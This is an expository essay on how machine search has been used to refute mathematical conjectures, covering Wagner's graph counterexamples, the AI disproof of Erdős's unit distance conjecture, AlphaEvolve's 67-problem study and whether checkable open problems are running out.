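For a fixed number of vertices, the right-hand side is constant, so the program only has to lower $\lambda_1 + \mu$. The evaluator also has to check that the graph is connected, because a graph with no edges has $\lambda_1 = \mu = 0$ and would otherwise be accepted as a counterexample. Ghebleh and colleagues' sample code gives every disconnected graph a score of −1,000,000.

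### How the network learns

Wagner used the deep cross-entropy method, which treats a graph as a list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each pair of vertices. Four vertices form six pairs: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the list 111000 gives a star centred on vertex 1, and 100101 gives the path 1–2–3–4. A graph with 19 vertices takes 171 decisions.

At each decision, the neural network receives two lists, one showing the edges accepted so far and the other showing which pair comes next. It returns a probability, and the program accepts the pair with that probability. After producing a large batch of graphs, the program scores them all and keeps the best, say the top 10%. On four vertices, the star scores 2.73 and the path 3.62, so the star is more likely to be kept. The program then adjusts the network to make the choices in the graphs it kept more likely.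 For example, if the network accepts the pair 1–2 half the time but 80% of the best graphs contain that edge, training moves the probability from 0.5 towards 0.8. The program then produces a new batch and repeats the process.

Ghebleh and colleagues point out that the scores are used only to rank the graphs, so the margin between two scores doesn't matter. They also describe how the graphs in a batch become more alike as training goes on, until most of them are copies of one graph that may not be the best. To counter this, their version makes more of the decisions at random whenever the best score stops improving.

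Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, considered this method the closest thing yet to an easy, flexible tool for exploring possible counterexamples.

### The graph with 19 vertices

Wagner ran the program on graphs with 19 vertices. The batches soon consisted of graphs with few edges, then of trees (connected graphs without closed loops), and finally of trees with two large hubs. After 5,000 iterations the scores fell slightly below the threshold. A successful run typically took a few hours on an ordinary computer.

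Trees do best because any other connected graph can be reduced to a tree with the same matching number and a smaller largest eigenvalue. To do this, we choose one of the graph's largest matchings and delete edges outside it for as long as the graph stays connected.

One counterexample has two centres, each joined to 8 leaves of its own and to a shared middle vertex. If each leaf has the value 1, each centre $\sqrt{10}$ and the middle vertex 2, then the values of any vertex's neighbours add up to $\sqrt{10}$ times its own value. The sums are $\sqrt{10}$ for a leaf, $8 + 2 = 10$ for a centre and $2\sqrt{10}$ for the middle vertex. Since all the values are positive, $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{10}$. Every edge ends at one of the two centres, so $\mu = 2$. The sum $\lambda_1 + \mu$ is about 5.162, below the threshold $\sqrt{18} + 1 \approx 5.243$.

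This must be the tree that Wagner found. He reports a "balanced double star" with 19 vertices, largest eigenvalue $\sqrt{10}$ and matching number 2. Any tree with matching number 2 has two vertices that together touch every edge, so it consists of two centres and their leaves, plus one shared neighbour if the centres are not adjacent. With 19 vertices, the largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt{10}$ only if the centres share a neighbour and have 8 leaves each.

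With 7 leaves each, the two sides of the conjecture are equal, since $3 + 2 = 4 + 1$. With $k$ leaves each, $\lambda_1$ is $\sqrt{k+2}$ and the threshold is $\sqrt{2k+2} + 1$. Every $k \geq 8$ therefore gives a counterexample, and the amount by which the conjecture fails grows without bound as $k$ increases.

Wagner wrote that the conjecture "appears to be true" for graphs with up to 18 vertices, but it already fails at 18. Give one centre 7 leaves and the other 8. Then $\lambda_1^2$ is the larger solution of

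$$\frac{1}{x-7} + \frac{1}{x-8} = 1,$$

which is $(17+\sqrt5)/2$, so $\lambda_1$ is about 3.101. The sum is 5.101 and the threshold is 5.123. Wagner's searches missed this graph even though it differs from his own by a single leaf, so a failed search is weak evidence that a conjecture is true.

### A conjecture that nobody had posed

*Adaptive Monte Carlo search for conjecture refutation in graph theory* (Vito and Stefanus, 2023) describes how AutoGraphiX, the source of this conjecture, works. It adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two quantities, then searches for the graph that minimizes or maximizes the result for each number of vertices. The formula for the conjectured bound comes from the values for these graphs. Among small graphs, a search for small values of $\lambda_1 + \mu$ would find none lower than the star's, which is exactly $\sqrt{n-1} + 1$. AutoGraphiX probably proposed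 the conjecture because it had searched only small graphs, and another program refuted it by searching slightly larger ones.

So there was little significance to borrow. The conjecture had appeared in a survey of automated conjectures, and at least one specialist, Dragan Stevanović, cared enough to work on it. He published a refutation in 2010, with counterexamples on about 600 vertices. Wagner learned of this only after finding his own counterexample, so his contribution to the problem was a much smaller example. He wrote that he had refuted none of the field's most famous conjectures, described the problems he did solve as lesser known, and presented his main contribution as a demonstration of the method.

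Some of Wagner's other results could borrow more significance because they answered questions people had already asked. Mustapha Aouchiche and Pierre Hansen had conjectured a stronger form of a theorem about distances in graphs. After a few days on graphs with 30 vertices, the network had found no counterexample, but its best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner stopped the run and enlarged this shape himself. A path of 13 vertices with 190 leaves attached next to its midpoint refuted the conjecture, so the theorem can't be strengthened in that way.

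Karen Collins had conjectured that two polynomials calculated from any tree have their largest coefficients in matching places. The network found a tree with 48 vertices in which those places are far apart. Wagner then studied the tree's structure himself and proved that infinitely many trees violate the conjecture by a wide margin. This theorem is more informative than the single tree.

Refuting machine-made conjectures in bulk is closer to quality control. Ghebleh and colleagues tested 68 bounds on another eigenvalue. The bounds came from an earlier project, which had generated 1,499 candidates automatically and discarded those that failed on small graphs. Their program refuted 25 of the 68, mostly with graphs of 20 vertices. These refutations are useful to anyone who might have tried to prove one of the 25, but few will matter individually if one program can produce hundreds of bounds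 and another can refute a third of them.

### When a refutation turns out to be easy

Vito and Stefanus report that Roucairol and Cazenave later refuted the same AutoGraphiX conjecture within seconds, using methods based on Monte Carlo search. In one such method, the program starts with a small tree and considers every way to attach a leaf or insert a vertex into an edge. It tries random further moves after each option, then follows the option with the best outcome. These moves always produce trees, so the method builds in information that Wagner had deliberately withheld from his network. Simple enumeration would also have worked, because a computer can check all 123,867 different trees with 18 vertices.

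An easy search does not by itself make a result less significant, because a false conjecture has the same consequences however long the search took. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) collects the reactions of nine mathematicians to the OpenAI result. One of them, Daniel Litt, mentions the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known conjectures that mathematicians eventually proved with fairly short, clever arguments. Both questions were important even though their proofs were short.

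But an easy refutation suggests that few people had tried to settle the question, and it is unlikely to contain new methods. Both points make the counterexample to the AutoGraphiX conjecture less significant.

Difficulty is also hard to judge in hindsight. In the same remarks, Gowers proposes measuring it by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the 19-vertex tree, "try two stars" might be enough. He suspects that the hints for the unit distance disproof would also be fairly short, and that the first would be to look for a counterexample. He had thought about the problem a little himself but had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

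### Disproving the unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others at distance 5, at offsets such as (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, −3). Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into about $6n$ unit distances.

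Writing the step $(a, b)$ as the complex number $a + bi$ shows why some distances are so common. The primes 5 and 13 then factor as $(2+i)(2-i)$ and $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives different steps of the same length, such as $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$, which both have squared length 65. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of steps but requires a larger grid. Erdős's construction therefore gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$, and the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that the exponent tends to 1 for every construction. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

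The OpenAI model found point sets with arbitrarily large $n$ whose exponent stays above a fixed number greater than 1. It replaced the complex numbers $a + bi$ with larger number systems called number fields. The degree of a field is the number of rational coordinates needed to specify one of its members. Erdős had used more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues fixes the prime at 101 and increases the degree. As the degree grows, 101 splits into more pairs of factors, and each pair offers another choice.

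Each number in one of these fields of degree $2f$ corresponds to $f$ complex values. Alon and colleagues take a bounded region of a lattice of these numbers and keep only one value for each, which gives a set of points in the plane. They choose fields in which, if one of a number's values has absolute value 1, all of them do, so a unit step in the plane is also short in the other values. The number of points and the average number of unit neighbours per point both grow exponentially with $f$. The average is therefore at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out.

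Failures of unique factorization could cancel this gain. Kummer found that unique factorization can fail in number fields, and the worse it fails, the fewer of the choices yield usable steps. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, already well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, gives an infinite sequence of fields of growing degree in which this loss stays small enough to preserve the gain.

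### A disproof without a graded score

Wagner's kind of search could not have produced this result, because the conjecture concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and no single set of points refutes it. In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, so the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the $2n$ of an ordinary square grid only when $n$ has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits.

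According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning system that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The model wrote a proof, which mathematicians inside and outside the company checked. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) later formalized the main theorem in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two older results that its developers compared with the published sources by hand.

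This case, like Wagner's, has borrowed significance, and a lot of it. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. A month before the announcement, Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who assumed that all Erdős problems were trivial. Erdős had offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later $500. He made clear that a disproof would count as well as a proof, so we know this is a kind of answer he wanted.

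Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. But two of the number theorists who contributed remarks, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never heard of the problem.

People also improved the argument quickly. The model's version controlled how a large number of primes split, and Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. A suggestion by Victor Wang led to a simpler sequence of fields. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then sharpened each step and raised the exponent to 1.014. The disproof has therefore given people a score to improve by computer search, although that kind of search couldn't have found the disproof itself. Sawin suggests such a search for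 better parameters, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one attempt to improve bounds of this kind.

### Why a proof might have been worth more

Bloom wrote that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's own. He expected some people in the field to be disappointed, because the disproof contains neither the powerful new geometric tools nor the unsuspected facts about structure that a proof would probably have needed.

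Gowers had a similar reaction. He first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. For comparison, he cited Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related question, how few different distances $n$ points can have. Their proof brought unexpected tools into geometry that solved many further problems.

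This difference arises because a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have had to cover every set of points, and so explain something they all have in common. A disproof needs only one family of examples, and it may not help us understand any other set. The same is true of the AutoGraphiX conjecture, since a double star doesn't show how $\lambda_1$ and $\mu$ are related in other graphs.

However, the comparison is a weak complaint about this particular result, because the conjecture is false and could never have been proved. Mathematicians also lost less than it might seem, because Guth and Katz had already proved a major consequence of the conjecture by other means. They showed that $n$ points always have nearly $n$ different distances between them. The conjecture would have implied this because, if no distance could occur much more than $n$ times, the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs of points would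 need nearly $n$ different distances.

The disproof also corrected a belief that had misdirected work on the problem. Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Even those who looked for a counterexample had little to guide them. Sawin explains that the natural generalization of Erdős's construction to any other fixed number field gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests that a more complicated field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried fields of bounded degree and made no progress. Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the machine's, but that without the machine's claim nobody would have had reason to assemble one.

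### What other mathematicians did with it

The best answer to Bloom's reservation is the work that followed, some of it his own. Before the end of May 2026, he, Sawin and two colleagues had used a related construction to disprove another well-known conjecture, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026).

This conjecture is about adding and multiplying the members of a finite set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two members (allowing a member to be used twice) and 9 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and only 7 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set of $N$ numbers, at least one of the two counts is close to $N^2$, meaning that its exponent approaches 2 as $N$ grows. The new construction keeps both exponents below a fixed number less than 2.

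In October 2026, Lemley and Chew showed in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the sets this construction produces obey the conjecture if the number field stays fixed, so the construction needs fields of growing degree. The step Shankar had singled out in the model's proof, fixing the primes and letting the field grow, is therefore essential here too. *Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent* (2026) gives an explicit bound on how low the larger exponent can be.

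Interest has also returned to the upper bound in the original problem. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) released *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt to improve the 1984 bound. He had written most of it between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck.

These developments support placing a high value on the result, but they don't show that every disproof of the conjecture would have been as valuable. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, an article in the online newsletter Understanding AI, describes the proof as a clever application of existing ideas without any genuinely new technique. That is fair for the individual tools, since earlier work had used both the sequences of fields and the method for finding unit steps for other purposes. But combining them to answer a question about points in the plane was new,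 and people could reuse the combination because they had a proof to read.

The method may not extend much further within geometry. Sawin examined two obvious next targets, the number of distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime factor multiplies the number of choices by at least 2, but in the distinct distances problem, a prime factor of size $q$ improves the count by a factor of only $1 + 1/q$, too little to offset the construction's losses elsewhere.

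## Sixty-seven problems at once: problem choice, expert advice and results that led further

Cap sets, kissing numbers and the unit distance conjecture became well-known test cases because a machine succeeded on them. They can't show how often a search fails, or how much a success depends on the people who prepared it. Georgiev and colleagues' study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems gives better evidence on both points, because they set out to report every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the four mathematicians took up a new problem every day or two for a few months. Setting one up took no more than a few hours on average.

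### Two ways to run AlphaEvolve

The programs that AlphaEvolve evolves can construct an object directly or search for one. For cap sets in dimension 3, a program might output the nine points $(x, y, x^2+y^2)$, or it might keep adding and deleting points and return the largest cap set it reached. Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search, a method they call search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds.

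Having a slow language model write search programs makes good use of it, because each call produces a new way of searching, which can then test millions of candidates with little compute. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do well later. A series of programs often produces the final object, so learning from it usually requires studying the object instead of the code.

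In generalizer mode, a single program has to solve the problem for every size $n$, and its score is an average over many sizes. The researchers tried this on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n \times n$ grid, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. An easy arrangement uses $2n-2$ tiles, or 4,048 for $n = 2025$. When $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt n - 3$, or 2,112 for $n = 2025$. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement for every perfect square, but it could not prove that the arrangement was optimal. The researchers had scored it only on perfect squares, and its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

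### What the results add up to

Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. The paper gives no total, but the improvements it describes for individual problems also add up to 23 if borderline cases are excluded. One such case is splitting $N!$ into $N$ large factors, where AlphaEvolve beat an early benchmark, but exact calculations later showed that it had often fallen short of the best possible answer.

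The 36 matches cover different outcomes. Mathematicians had already proved the answer to at least nine of the 67 problems, so nobody could have improved on it. In several of these, the language model guessed the right function within an attempt or two, probably because it recognized the problem. For other problems, mathematicians had only conjectured that the best known answer was optimal, so a match means that a search for a counterexample failed. In *math discovery at scale* (2025), a blog post about the study, Tao writes that AlphaEvolve disproved no major open conjecture. The conjectures may be true, or AlphaEvolve may have repeated obvious attempts that other people had made privately. Tao thinks such failures are worth recording, because mathematicians now pass them on only as folklore, if at all.

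The improvements were mostly small. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his team, who were not experts in many of these areas, got comparable results in a day or two. The study's main evidence in AlphaEvolve's favour is therefore that it reduced the time and expertise needed.

### Problems that fit a score

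Georgiev et al. took their problems from the mathematical literature. Colleagues suggested some of them, and one came from an AI literature search. Most of the problems involve finding bounds on a number, so the success rate of 23 in 67 doesn't show how well AlphaEvolve would do on mathematics in general. The improvements are also unevenly spread, since about half are better arrangements of points or shapes, such as 11 unit cubes packed into a cube with sides of about 2.895 instead of 2.912.

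Scoring also limits which parts of a problem AlphaEvolve can attempt, so a famous problem can be on the list while the part that mathematicians most admire is out of reach. For example, one problem asks how little volume a collection of thin prisms can occupy if they point in $n^2$ different directions. Wang and Zahl recently proved that the volume can't shrink as fast as any fixed power of $1/n$, a result that Georgiev and colleagues call remarkable. AlphaEvolve had no feasible way to reproduce that lower bound, so they tested it only on upper bounds, where it found arrangements with less volume than earlier ones for $n$ up to 64.

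Another problem concerns how often $n$ points can lie on $m$ lines. Mathematicians know the maximum number of these incidences up to a constant factor, and now want a description of all the arrangements that come close to it. A program can't easily score a description, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve maximize the number of incidences. It found grid-based arrangements that mathematicians already knew.

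The direct effect of this selection on mathematics may be small, since a search in one area takes few resources from the others. The indirect effect could be larger, because once somebody has written an evaluator for a problem, other teams can reuse it, as the developers of CodeEvolve did with problems from AlphaEvolve's list. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* calls for a scalable supply of unsolved, meaningful problems, but its own problems all have answers that a program can check. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, draws on a wider range of sources, citing the problem repository from the 67-problem study alongside lists of open questions in group theory and low-dimensional topology. The 67-problem study has no data on whether scorable problems will draw mathematicians' own time away from the rest.

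Progress could be uneven even among scorable problems. Tao writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve struggled with analytic number theory, even when given suitable hints by experts. He wasn't sure whether the prompts or the problems were the cause.

However, a search for a high score can also lead people to mathematics that nobody had thought of scoring. In October 2025, Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about orderings of a deck of cards. If each arrow between orderings represents a swap of two cards, the orderings on the routes from one ordering to another form a Bruhat interval. With three cards, the interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312, and the four orderings form a square. Ellenberg and his colleagues wanted intervals that scored high on a particular measure of complexity, and AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code to find them. Ellenberg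 noticed that when the number of cards is a power of 2, the program shrinks to about five lines. The group analysed this short version and found that its intervals were enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a square. Quanta Magazine quotes Williamson, one of the group, saying that this structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

### What expert advice added

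The person running AlphaEvolve also writes a prompt, which can contain advice. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They base this on experience, not on a measured comparison of users. They did run several problems with and without advice, and some of the differences are large.

The clearest case involves Nikodym sets. Take a $q \times q$ grid of points whose coordinates belong to a finite field, a number system with only $q$ members (for a prime $q$, the remainders after division by $q$). A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The whole grid qualifies, so the question is how many of its $q^2$ points one can remove. When $q$ is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to reach a size of

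$$q^2 - q^{3/2} + O(q \log q),$$

where $O(q \log q)$ stands for an error of at most a constant times $q \log q$.

Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size $q^2 - O(q\log q)$. The researchers then repeated the experiment after telling it that the better size was possible. It immediately found sets of size $q^2 - cq^{3/2}$ for a small constant $c$, and eventually several constructions that reached the known size. For $q = 101^2 = 10{,}201$, $q^{3/2}$ is about 1,030,000 and $q \log q$ is about 94,000. Ignoring constants, AlphaEvolve therefore removed about eleven times as many points with the hint, and this factor increases with $q$.

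The researchers could give this hint only because somebody had already found such sets. On an open problem, nobody knows what size is possible, but experts can sometimes make a good guess at what the answer looks like. For example, an earlier team that included Wagner had looked for the largest set of points in a $64 \times 64$ grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The best sets they knew had 28 points in the $16 \times 16$ grid and 56 in the $32 \times 32$ grid, so they guessed that 112 was possible in the $64 \times 64$ grid. After trying for many months, they had reached only 110. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier sets and advised AlphaEvolve to look for something close to four-fold symmetry, with most of the points near the edge. After a few days it found a set of 112.

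Advice can also be a known method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for $n = 6$, and its score, the square of its size divided by $n$, is $16/6$, or about 2.667. Lower scores are better, and the record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this on its own. When the researchers gave it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set, it reached 2.6390.

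On other problems, advice helped, but AlphaEvolve still fell far short of the best possible result. The researchers asked it for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of the terms at positions $d, 2d, 3d, \dots$ stays between −2 and 2 inclusive for every $d$. Its progress slowed at 200 terms. With advice to try patterns that respect multiplication, it reached 380 in the same time, but the maximum is known to be 1,160.

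Advice can also narrow a search. Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve develops a suggestion as far as it can but keeps to the same general idea. In a problem about averages of functions, hints based on a published construction raised its bound from 1.5 to about 1.533. The new candidates were essentially variations on the hint, and the bound stayed below the true value of about 1.5675.

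Some of the improvements needed no advice. One problem compares the number of distinct sums with the number of distinct differences from a set of whole numbers. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the relevant exponent from 1.0598 to 1.1219 without hints. So people sometimes only have to choose a problem and supply an evaluator, but in many of the other cases they also supplied part of the answer.

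Georgiev and colleagues suggest running tools like AlphaEvolve on large classes of bounds and conjectures, and labelling those on which the tools make no progress as "AlphaEvolve-hard", so that mathematicians can direct their effort accordingly. The label would be useful only with a record of the advice, the language model and the computing time behind it. The planar Nikodym problem, for example, would have been labelled hard before the hint but not afterwards. A tool can also make no progress because the best known answer is already optimal, as may be the case for many of the conjectures they tested.

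### Results that outgrew their scores

In some of the experiments, what people learned from AlphaEvolve's output was worth far more than the gain in the score.

One involves Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. Working with three coordinates modulo a prime $p$, AlphaEvolve found a construction that gives a Kakeya set of at most

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

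points for every prime $p$ that is one more than a multiple of 4. For $p = 13$, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error of at most a constant times $p$, so the gain was tiny.

The evaluator had tested the construction only on particular primes. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then used AlphaEvolve's program to derive the formula and a human-readable proof that covers all the primes in question. Another Google system, AlphaProof, formalized that proof in Lean so that a program could check it. AlphaEvolve could not have produced either proof on its own.

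The same process worked less well in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that most of the construction matched one Bukh and Chao had already published. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao acknowledges that AlphaEvolve may have learned the published construction from its training data.

Nikodym sets in three dimensions led to a more substantial result. AlphaEvolve found new sets by removing complicated curved surfaces from the whole space. Analysing these sets with Deep Think, the researchers found that removing points at random would have worked better, which Tao admits was an obvious thing to try. A leaderboard would therefore have dropped AlphaEvolve's sets once somebody entered a random one. But the surfaces gave Tao the idea of combining the two methods. Removing randomly chosen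 surfaces of low degree, with some cleaning up afterwards, beats both the algebraic and the random constructions. It removes about $2.44\,p^2\log p$ points for large $p$, which improved on the best known construction, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

Work on the arithmetic Kakeya problem led furthest beyond the score itself. The problem concerns entropy, which measures how spread out a random quantity is. A quantity with $k$ equally likely values has entropy $\log k$. The problem is to find how much larger the entropy of $X-Y$ can be when $X$, $Y$ and $X+Y$ all have low entropy.

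Let the pair $(X,Y)$ be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), each with probability 1/3. Then $X$, $Y$ and $X+Y$ each take one value with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, so each has an entropy of about 0.637. But $X-Y$ takes three values with equal probability, so its entropy is $\log 3$, or about 1.099. The ratio of the second entropy to the first is 1.726, close to the best ratio known before the study, 1.77898. Mathematicians have proved that no pair can give a ratio above 11/6, or about 1.833.

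AlphaEvolve improved this record only in the eighth decimal place. In a version that also requires $X+2Y$ to have low entropy, it raised the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668. The researchers then asked for one program to handle hundreds of versions, and noticed that its probabilities resembled a bell curve on a grid of whole numbers.

This pattern led Tao to a theorem about replacing $X-Y$ with $X + \frac{a}{b}Y$. As the fraction $a/b$ gets more complicated, the largest possible ratio approaches 2 from below, and the gap lies between two constant multiples of $1/\log(2+|a|+|b|)$. AlphaEvolve's examples inspired the lower bound. Tao guessed that a matching upper bound held and proved it using existing methods. The theorem doesn't settle the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, according to which the ratio can be brought as close to 1 as we like by requiring more combinations to have low entropy.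 But it covers infinitely many cases and bounds the ratio from both sides, which the search could not have done.

AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake in the researchers' reasoning. They were studying polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and comparing the roots with the critical points, where the derivative is zero. For degree 5, they believed that the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' distances from zero could be as much as 0.6 times the same sum for the roots. But in the polynomials AlphaEvolve found, this ratio never exceeded 19/35, or about 0.543. To reach 0.6, the roots would have to be real numbers of equal size, and five such numbers can't add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues conjectured a sharper inequality for every odd degree above 4, and a related one for all degrees from 4 upwards. By the time they revised the paper in December 2025, seven weeks after its release,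 Tang had proved both.

### A better constant with nothing to read

The autocorrelation problem concerns the peak in the distribution of a sum. AlphaEvolve reached its upper bound of 1.5032 after Georgiev and colleagues told it about a suitable optimization method. This closed about 3% of the gap between the known bounds. With the cheapest language model, beating the previous record cost only a few dollars.

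The distribution behind the new bound is highly irregular, and the researchers report no pattern in it. An older distribution has the density $1/\sqrt{2x + 1/2}$, up to a constant factor, and gives a bound of $\pi/2$, or about 1.571. That bound is worse, but the formula is simple enough that people once conjectured it was optimal. The constant bears on how large a set of whole numbers can be if all its pairwise sums are different, but a theorist can do much less with the irregular distribution than with the bell curves.

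A larger gain would not necessarily have helped. A related constant measures how closely the distribution of such a sum can resemble a flat one, and it can't be greater than 1. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961, which closed about 65% of the gap to 1. The function it used has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that the researchers had difficulty plotting it. They expect more steps to raise the bound further, but it is still unknown whether the constant is strictly less than 1.

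### Within reach of known ideas

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

Much of the evidence in the study supports the first claim. Besides the Kakeya set that resembled Bukh and Chao's, AlphaEvolve produced a familiar idea when the researchers tried a version of the sum-product problem in arithmetic modulo a prime. The result seemed to beat the best known exponent, 3/2, slightly. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve had reinvented something similar to Erdős and Szemerédi's original construction, using whole-number combinations of 1 and $i$. The apparent gain came from the small size of the sets and would disappear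 as they grew.

The second claim is harder to test on these 67 problems. The researchers chose most of them because a construction could improve a bound, and few such problems clearly require a new theory. AlphaEvolve's failure to disprove famous conjectures is weak evidence, because the conjectures may be true.

A result can also be important even if known ideas were enough to reach it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined existing tools, and nobody had tried the random Nikodym construction, although it was obvious in retrospect. But when known ideas are enough, people can often catch up with the machine. For another problem about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 whole numbers to raise a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Other mathematicians then reached 1.173 by returning to methods closer to those behind the old record.

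## Whether human-posed checkable problems are running out

A search can borrow significance from recognized problems only while some remain open. The researchers who ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems started a new one every day or two, and later systems have produced answers in much larger batches. The supply could conceivably run out.

Whether checkable problems are running out depends on the kind of problem. Scored problems have a measure of how good a solution is, such as the number of points in a cap set. A proof could settle a precise conjecture, but there is usually no measure of partial progress. Mathematicians also have open-ended aims, such as finding the right theory of some phenomenon, where nobody can yet write down what would count as success.

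### Scored problems

A scored problem remains usable after someone finds a better construction. The kissing number problem in dimension 11, for example, is still open after several new records. Easy improvements may run out much sooner than the problems do, as more teams run similar systems on the same evaluators.

New scored problems arrive slowly because people have to write the evaluators. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count 50 problems in Epoch's Open Problems set and 101 in HorizonMath, a similar benchmark, and some of these have only a yes-or-no check. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, the main cost of the set is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take a lot of work. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems whose verifiers couldn't reliably recognize a correct solution.

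The number of open problems in such a set also overstates how many solutions are left to find. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form, so those would stay on the list no matter how good the search became.

### Counting the Erdős problems

Bloom's website is the best record of a stock of precise conjectures. In April 2024 it listed 589 problems, 159 of them solved, according to the MetaFilter post *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024). Scientific American gave a total of 1,179 in February 2026, and Quanta Magazine reported 565 solved and 652 open problems in August. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems charts the maintainers' database as of 17 October.

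| Date | Listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 |
| February 2026 | 1,179 | not given | not given |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The number of open problems on the list rose by half in two and a half years, even as people and machines solved them faster than ever. Erdős died in 1996, and the list grew because Bloom was still collecting problems from more than 1,000 scattered papers. Its growth therefore doesn't show that people pose problems as fast as others solve them. Collecting has since slowed, and between August and October 2026 the list gained 4 problems while 11 moved to the solved column.

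A problem can also move to that column because somebody finds an old answer. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

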